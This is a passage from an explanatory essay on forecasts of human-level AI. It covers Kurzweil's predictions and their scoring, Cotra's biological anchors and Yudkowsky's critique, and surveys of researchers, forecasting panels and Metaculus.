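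Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world was on schedule. The newer book describes a more modest change, from thousands of times the brain's capacity in the 2030s to millions of times by 2045. That increase takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the current pace, which fits his dates. So he seems to have kept the 2045 date and lowered the amount of computing required by then.

In *Futurist predictions*, the engineer Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil should not have expected the faster growth, because he relied on the shape of a curve without asking what produced the trend. Kurzweil had drawn the curve through recent silicon chips and one much older point from before silicon, which bent it upwards. Chip designers at the time knew that the recent burst of speed was temporary. They also expected the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power,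 which had let them make chips faster with each generation.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. They concluded that the grand version, which covers biological evolution and all of technology, is almost certainly wrong, because a few more meteor impacts could have delayed life by hundreds of millions of years and a worse Black Death could have delayed European industry. The narrow version, which covers only computing over the previous fifty years, did much better, because it's hard to think of a plausible event that would have stopped computers from getting cheaper while industrial civilisation carried on. The hardware half of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast depends only on this narrow version.

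### What happens if the brain estimate is wrong

Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, but even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 is useful for picking a date, because under exponential growth a large error causes only a modest delay. Underestimating by a factor of 1,000 adds almost exactly ten doublings, so if price-performance doubles every year, the hardware arrives ten years later than Kurzweil expected. The table gives the delay in years for other errors and growth rates.

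| The brain needs this much more computation | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 27 | 50 |

The forecast date depends as much on the growth rate of computing power as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A millionfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by about 20 years if computing power doubles every year, while a thousandfold error shifts it by about 25 years if doubling takes two and a half years.

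Hardware delays may not delay human-level AI by the same amount. Suppose the brain needs 1,000 times more computation than Kurzweil thought and price-performance doubles yearly. Personal computers would then reach brain level in 2030 instead of 2020. But he already expected the software to take until the mid-2020s, so his 2029 forecast would slip by perhaps a year or two.

The hardware has in fact run late. For 2009 he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops, which is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same as his 1999 figure for the brain. IBM's Sequoia reached that level in 2012. The cheaper machines slipped further. He expected a personal computer with that much power by 2019, and the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive iMac Pro that could do about 11 trillion operations a second. That is some 1,800 times too few, or more than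 a decade of progress at the current pace. (Chips designed for the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks give much more for the money, so the comparison is a bit unfair to Kurzweil.)

Sequoia raises another problem for the method. If human-level AI required only 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a national laboratory in California had enough computing power in 2012, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

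### The complexity brake

Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't sufficient. In 2005 he argued that researchers would learn the brain's methods by reverse-engineering it. He said that scanner resolution was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that scientists were turning the new data into working models of brain regions fairly quickly. He concluded that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too. AI Impacts noticed that he never converts this growth into years or compares it with the growth in hardware, so his argument gives no particular reason to expect the software by 2029 rather than, say, 2060.

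Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they considered three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected that none would succeed before 2045. They argued that even copying a brain requires a good account of how its parts behave, and AI research seemed to them a long way from building a mind from scratch.

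They called their main reason the complexity brake. Each discovery about the brain reveals more detail that needs explaining, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Scientific progress is also irregular. The discovery that connections between neurons strengthen with use was a big step that nobody could have predicted from a smooth trend. If the brake is strong enough, understanding of the brain can advance slowly even while scanners double their resolution every year.

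Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book, since he cited only an essay from 2001. His more substantial reply was that the brain has too many connections for the genome to specify each one. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because much of it is repetitive. It must therefore contain a fairly short set of instructions that the growing brain applies repeatedly, and scientists need to understand those instructions rather than every connection.

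This is a good answer to the claim that every part of the brain is unique, but a weaker answer to the complexity brake, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people spent centuries working out how to play well. The genome also leaves out everything a brain learns after birth.

AI Impacts thought Allen hadn't given enough evidence either. He described progress as slow and the distance as long, but without numbers one can't tell whether progress will cover that distance by 2045.

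Kurzweil and Allen were probably both wrong about where the software would come from. Engineers have since built systems that write, translate and prove theorems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain. This is the third route, building something from scratch, which Allen considered a remote prospect. It isn't reverse-engineering the brain, although the first neural networks were loosely based on neurons.

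Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a history of neural networks that supports his emphasis on computing power. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a single-layer network, could recognise printed letters but did badly when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks can't solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tested his idea. Networks with many layers became widely successful only in the 2010s. The price-performance of computing improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

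This method was invented fifty years before computing was cheap enough for it to work. That gives Kurzweil some support, although researchers also needed new training techniques and internet-sized collections of text and images. Still, progress in software seems to depend more on hardware than Allen assumed, because cheap computing lets researchers try many more ideas, including some old ones that turn out to work.

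### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has often answered his critics by pointing to his record. In his 2010 essay he checked 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would probably come true within a year or two, which together make up the 86% that his admirers repeat. He had previously counted 108 predictions in the same book and gave himself credit for 102, or 94%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

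Armstrong and colleagues divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers. Each volunteer judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. Of the 531 judgements, made on a five-point scale, 27% were true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false, and 11% impossible to decide. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, though its organisers neither blinded nor randomised the exercise.

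Armstrong repeated the assessment with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, also from the 1999 book. The 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists them as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Who did the scoring | Predictions for | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly |
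|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between 86% and 42%. Kurzweil still scores 78% if his 12 near misses count as failures, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed him two extra years.

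Most of the difference seems to come from how the predictions are interpreted. An ordinary reader in 2009 would probably have judged the following three wrong. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. He predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To assess this, he imagined somebody at a desk, counted the printer, and pointed out that multicore chips would soon push the total past twelve.

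John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, objected that Kurzweil calls literal readings of his predictions short-sighted but defends the predictions on their exact wording. When a critic noted that hardly anyone wore glasses that project images into the eye, Kurzweil replied that his prediction was correct because some such displays existed and he had never said they would be common.

Splitting predictions into separate statements can also change the accuracy score. In the comments on Armstrong's earlier write-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*, one rater mentioned a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, followed by a remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two statements. The rater marked the first false and the second true, so an ambitious mistake and a safe guess together scored 50%. Another commenter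 pointed out that many of the predictions are far from independent. Several depend on the same trends in computing and would come true or fail together, so the 172 statements amount to fewer than 172 separate tests.

None of these percentages measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong's instructions for the 2019 round, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told raters to ignore difficulty, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true. One of Kurzweil's best-scoring predictions for 2019 was that there would still be a human underclass. But many of his predictions were quite specific, which is why Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive. They were much less impressed by how he marked his own predictions. They took the gap between his scores and theirs as a sign that he doesn't use feedback well, and advised readers to trust his model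 more than his judgement.

Luu scores Kurzweil even lower, at 7%, but he used a different list of predictions, taken from Wikipedia. In one of them, from 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no lasting acceleration. Kurzweil had rounded up the current rate and then assumed it would grow exponentially.

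His record on AI may be better than these totals suggest. The five 2019 predictions that Armstrong's volunteers unanimously judged false were all about virtual reality and touch at a distance. A commenter who reviewed the 2019 list thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation had arrived only a few years before the deadline, and the commenter doubted that anyone extrapolating from the software trends of 1999 would have predicted them.

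Kurzweil has already said how he would judge a miss in 2029. He and Kapor put up $20,000 for their bet on the Turing test. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins the bet, but Ramona passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still have been "essentially correct", because Kapor implies that the real date is centuries away, if it comes at all. He has a point that he would have understood the world better than Kapor. But by that standard, his 2029 date is effectively a forecast of the early 2030s.

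### Biological anchors

Some AI researchers reached dates close to Kurzweil's by similar reasoning. At the end of 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg published his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and his mean estimate was 2028. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

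Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the approach much further in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kurzweil had asked when a cheap computer could do as much computation per second as a brain. But a neural network needs far more computation to learn a skill than to use it once, so Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative system.

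She started by estimating how many operations training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this number, so she used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a probability of being roughly right. Each anchor gives a range of possible values. Her central estimate for the brain, based on a review by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, was 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of Kurzweil's.

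| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and about age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks whose results are clear within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with results after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with results after weeks or years | 15% |
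| Genome | A network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

A horizon is how long a network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, so it can learn from billions of examples with little computation for each. A network that learns to run a company might have to make decisions for a simulated year before getting useful feedback, so each lesson would take far more computation. The total computation needed to train a transformative system therefore depends heavily on whether it can learn mostly from tasks with short horizons.

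A lifetime up to age 32 is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, which is 56 doublings more.

Cotra then estimated how soon developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that some developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and that the largest budget would double every two years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions give the largest training run that anyone could afford in each future year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of her probability distribution for the computation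 needed that falls below the size of that run.

That chance reached 50% in about 2050. Cotra considered 2040 a reasonable median under more aggressive assumptions and 2080 under more conservative ones. Her central date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but that's a coincidence, since her forecast doesn't require anyone to connect a brain to a computer. Her forecast is more comparable to his prediction for 2029, which is about twenty years earlier than her central date.

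In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 15%. She was now using a somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate the research needed to reach the rest, and she found it more plausible that systems could learn what they needed from short tasks. She had also seen bigger models keep improving for another two years. Cheaper chips had little to do with the change. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do fully remotely. These forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but all the movement has been towards Kurzweil.

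Her assumption that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every two and a half years now looks much too slow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, that would cut the requirement by a factor of more than 30,000, compared with 16 at her rate. The eight-month figure is uncertain, and it comes from text prediction, which may improve faster than the skills that matter most. But if it's roughly right, algorithms have been improving much faster than chip prices, and a forecaster who looked only at Kurzweil's price curve would have missed much of the progress.

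### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks this whole approach is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one can't work out how much an AI needs from how much a brain uses. He made an analogy with electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts. He thinks even a correct figure for the brain's operations per second is just as irrelevant to predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

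Yudkowsky also cited Moravec, who in 1988 used his estimate of the brain's computing power to predict that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did, but they didn't have human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that the computing power required depends on what researchers know how to do. The amount Moravec predicted would have been far too little with the methods of 1988, but it might be more than enough with much better methods than anyone has today. A forecaster who can't predict the methods therefore can't predict the requirement, and averaging six comparisons doesn't help if they are all unrelated to that requirement.

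Cotra had tried to account for this by having the computing requirement fall over time. Yudkowsky didn't think a steady halving could represent inventions like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which change what computing power can do. Her later revisions give his view some support, because she changed her forecast mostly after rethinking what AI has to do and how it learns, and brain measurements can't settle either question.

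Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month. He largely accepted that biological anchors can't pinpoint a year, but said he valued them for setting rough bounds. If training on the scale of evolution would probably be enough to produce transformative AI, and developers could afford something approaching that scale this century, then it's hard to be confident that transformative AI is more than a hundred years away. This argument bears on the view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, he granted that superintelligent AI might exist a century later but thought this less likely than many enthusiasts supposed. The argument is much less useful for deciding between 2029 and 2045.

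Training runs have already exceeded the lowest anchor, the computation in a human lifetime. Google reported that training its PaLM model in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice Cotra's basic figure for a lifetime. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or five hundred lifetimes. Neither model had an effect close to that of the Industrial Revolution. Matching a lifetime's computation was not enough with the methods of those years, which learned far less efficiently than a person does. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%, so this supports her judgement and counts against anyone who assumed that matching the brain's computation would be enough.

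A forecaster who believes that human-level AI needs 10³⁰ operations can use prices and budgets to estimate roughly when a company could first afford them, and rule out earlier dates. But price trends can't show whether 10³⁰ is the right number. Researchers have learned more about that by training larger models and testing what they can do.

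## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Every forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on judgement. Surveys collect that judgement from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have no published prediction to defend.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

The largest series of surveys began in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth edition, which researchers answered in December 2024. The main question is when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that are better and cheaper than people at every task.

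AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

That leaves a lot of room for bias, since people who find the subject exciting or frightening may be more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the project, addresses the related worry that people quit partway through, reporting that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page. But this doesn't rule out bias from the much larger group who never started. Most of the groups that the surveyors compared in 2023 responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but the opinions of people who didn't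 respond remain unknown.

The sample also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. If their staff expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, as their chief executives do, a complete sample would give an earlier date.

Some respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the machines to become that likely to exist. Others receive set numbers of years, such as 10 and 20, and estimate the probability that the machines will exist by then. Answers to the second version tend to imply later dates. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

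The date this average gives can differ from the typical respondent's. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's date, even though two of the three think it probably won't arrive by then.

The table gives the 50% dates from all four editions, together with those for a separate question about occupations.

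| Year of answers | Respondents analysed | Machines can do every task | Years ahead | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076. A new group of researchers gave 2060 for machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks. Yet the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, so they seem to have revised their near-term forecasts without revising their long-term ones.

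The forecast shifted by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six for the 2023 edition, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, so some of the shift might come from asking different people. The wider sample can't explain the further five-year shift in the 2024 edition, which also used six venues.

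Respondents gave the 2042 figure on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes, so anyone who expects a war or a long halt to AI research would need to add some years. They also answered before nearly everything that company leaders cited in 2026 when they announced the singularity, so a survey held today would probably give an earlier date.

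The combined forecast in 2023 also spanned a wide range of dates, with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Researchers whose median date is 2047 are therefore not ruling out Kurzweil's 2029, and their milestone is much harder to reach than his.

### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks: when will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? In 2024, their answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for tasks.

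The two dates can't both be right if taken literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining the patient, planning the operation, cutting, and reassuring the family. If machines can do every task by 2042, they can do all of these, and the same is true of every other occupation. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider what machines could do, not what employers would choose to use.

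The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One likely cause is the wording. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for patients or pupils. A respondent asked about "every task" may picture many small tasks and forget the ones that take a decade.

The order of the questions probably matters too. Before respondents give a date for all occupations, they consider four specific ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate, they are likely to give a late date. Respondents who are asked about tasks don't answer these preliminary questions.

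It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. Thinking of hard cases is usually good practice in forecasting, which favours the later date. But respondents might have picked occupations in which people prefer a human, even though they had been told to ignore that kind of advantage.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalyses the 2023 data and recommends combining the two sets of answers into a single forecast. He also shades the middle half of individual forecasts to show how much researchers disagree. Combining the answers is reasonable because the two questions are nearly the same, although it gives a date between the two that neither group chose. It would certainly be better than quoting 2042 alone, as most news stories do. The two questions give dates 56 years apart, a much larger gap than the 19 years by which the date for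 tasks moved over eight years of progress in AI.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

The surveys ask separately about the speed of later progress. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely a quantified version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the researchers' answers.

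| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the researchers in the earlier survey thought the argument was probably wrong, and fewer than a third thought it was probably right. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), slightly more than half of the 299 researchers who answered the question gave the argument at least an even chance. Opinion about how fast AI would advance had barely shifted, even though the expected arrival date had moved fourteen years closer.

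Responses to another question in the 2016 survey were much more favourable to singularity predictions. Researchers gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. Most of them therefore expect a great acceleration eventually, but doubt that it will come within a few years of such machines.

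A straight line between those two answers crosses 50% at sixteen years, which is also the gap between Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045. This estimate is crude, and Kurzweil's Singularity also requires people to merge with computers. But on speed alone, the typical researcher in 2016 was closer to Kurzweil than to Vinge, who wondered whether the change might take days or months.

Researchers gave similar answers a few years earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, and superintelligence less than thirty years later. The survey's milestone was lower than AI Impacts' because it covered most human professions rather than all of them.

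The answers about speed also make the late date for occupations harder to accept. Suppose machines can do every task in 2042 and technology is advancing ten times faster by 2072. If machines still can't do some occupation until 2098, that gap will have lasted through 26 years of tenfold progress, or about 260 years at the present rate. No single respondent has to believe this, because different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, but it suggests that one of the two groups hadn't thought through the consequences of its date.

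People may not give very good answers when asked to imagine a world with machines that don't exist yet. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a more concrete approach, in which forecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. This makes it easier to see which evidence would change people's minds. The pilot had only eight experts and ten other forecasters, so it is weak evidence of what the field thinks.

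In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI directly about recursive self-improvement, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews described a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Some 26% said such a system already exists, and another 21% expected one within two years. The 26% went further than Clark, who said the same month that full recursive self-improvement was still to come. They may have been thinking of AI systems that write much of the code for their successors, which is far short of continuing the process with little human help.

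### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts mostly surveys people who write technical papers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel that also includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It compares their forecasts with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, usually on geopolitical events. Panel members answer new questions every month, so the institute can follow the same people over time.

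Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the questions they answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
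- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. Someone who reads only the date will think that experts put the chance at 50%.

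| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and different people may have given those two answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance is about 40% by that year.

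The experts were predicting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will actually arrive. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040 might answer 2043 to allow time for colleagues to acknowledge it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a similar question in its first report. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each, with no option for "none of these". The average expert thought that 23% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario. A discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and that the institute corrected it after critics objected. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and still believe that those people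 will be wrong.

The panel also answered a question closer to the singularity itself, which was how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of human beings at level 10. In spring 2026 the experts thought level 8 most likely for AI, at 35%, and gave it a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would surely belong at level 10, though he doesn't expect it until 2045. So most of the panel thinks AI will be at least as important as electricity, and few expect something like the singularity by 2040.

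Average forecasts hide a lot of disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

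### Metaculus and Kurzweil's 2029

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gives much earlier dates. It combines users' forecasts into a community forecast and judges each question by criteria written in advance. Two of its questions are about general AI, and news reports often give the forecast dates without the criteria.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass a text-only Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chat programs. It must also score at least 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, score in the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, and explore every room of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

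The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges trying to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from its instructions. In July, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The median had changed little since early 2026, when TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gave a 50% chance by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2029.

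Detailed criteria make it possible to settle a question, but they also tie the date to some odd requirements. An AI that could do a lawyer's job wouldn't qualify if it couldn't build a model car, even though that failure would hardly make it less impressive. Forecasters also have to guess when someone will run all the tests on one system.

The table sets these forecasts beside Kurzweil's, using the standard that each forecaster actually gave.

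| Forecast | What AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a short text conversation test and three narrow tests | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Pass a demanding text-only Turing test; in his radio version, do basically anything a human can | 2029 |
| Cybernews poll | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | About 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a two-hour test with images and sound, two written tests and a robot test | 2032 |
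| AI Impacts, tasks | Do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat excellent professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 2057 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor also involves two-hour interviews, so the harder Metaculus question best matches that version of his prediction. That question adds images, sound and a robot, which could easily account for the three extra years. Metaculus forecasters therefore roughly agree with him on the Turing test.

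His radio version is vaguer, and the Cybernews poll is probably its closest match. In that poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, so the median answer falls near the early end of that last range. But a website's online poll of 103 people is weak evidence. Although 66% thought AGI exists already or will within five years, 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon.

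If "anything a human can do" means doing whole jobs as well as good professionals, Kurzweil expects it much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave it about a 20% chance of happening by 2039.

The largest real disagreement in the table is between those experts and the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would easily outperform professionals at office work, so the institute's AGI should arrive first. But its experts expect it about fifteen years later than the researchers expect the harder milestone, and the experts answered more than a year after the researchers. Some of this gap must come from the requirement that a system be on sale and that most of the panel agree. The rest probably comes from asking different people, or from the same effect that makes forecasts for tasks and occupations differ.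 The institute's question was also about occupations, and its date falls between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and occupations.

### How good these forecasts have been

MIRI collected past forecasts of human-level AI in a dataset, which AI Impacts later corrected and republished. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of its predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They found that experts contradicted one another widely, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

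A date that far away is convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience, but the speaker may have retired before anyone checks. Armstrong and Sotala also looked for evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, as sceptics often suspect of Kurzweil, and found none.

One explanation for experts' poor record at predicting human-level AI is that experts become good at prediction when they get quick, clear feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has seen a prediction of human-level AI come true, and building AI systems doesn't give researchers practice at predicting when it will arrive.

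The pattern isn't universal. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 experts, who split roughly evenly between expecting AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. The first group was wrong by 1992. The second group's forecast ran to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and was wrong by most definitions, though not absurdly so. People who publish predictions are also more likely to expect AI soon than people who answer a questionnaire, so MIRI's dataset probably exaggerates how optimistic researchers were.

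AI Impacts' latest date was 18 years ahead, which is within the familiar range, but its surveys don't show researchers always saying "about twenty years". If they did, the distance would stay the same while the date moved, and instead it fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Kurzweil's prediction doesn't fit the pattern either. In 1999 he predicted a date thirty years ahead, and he has never moved it, so it is now three years away.

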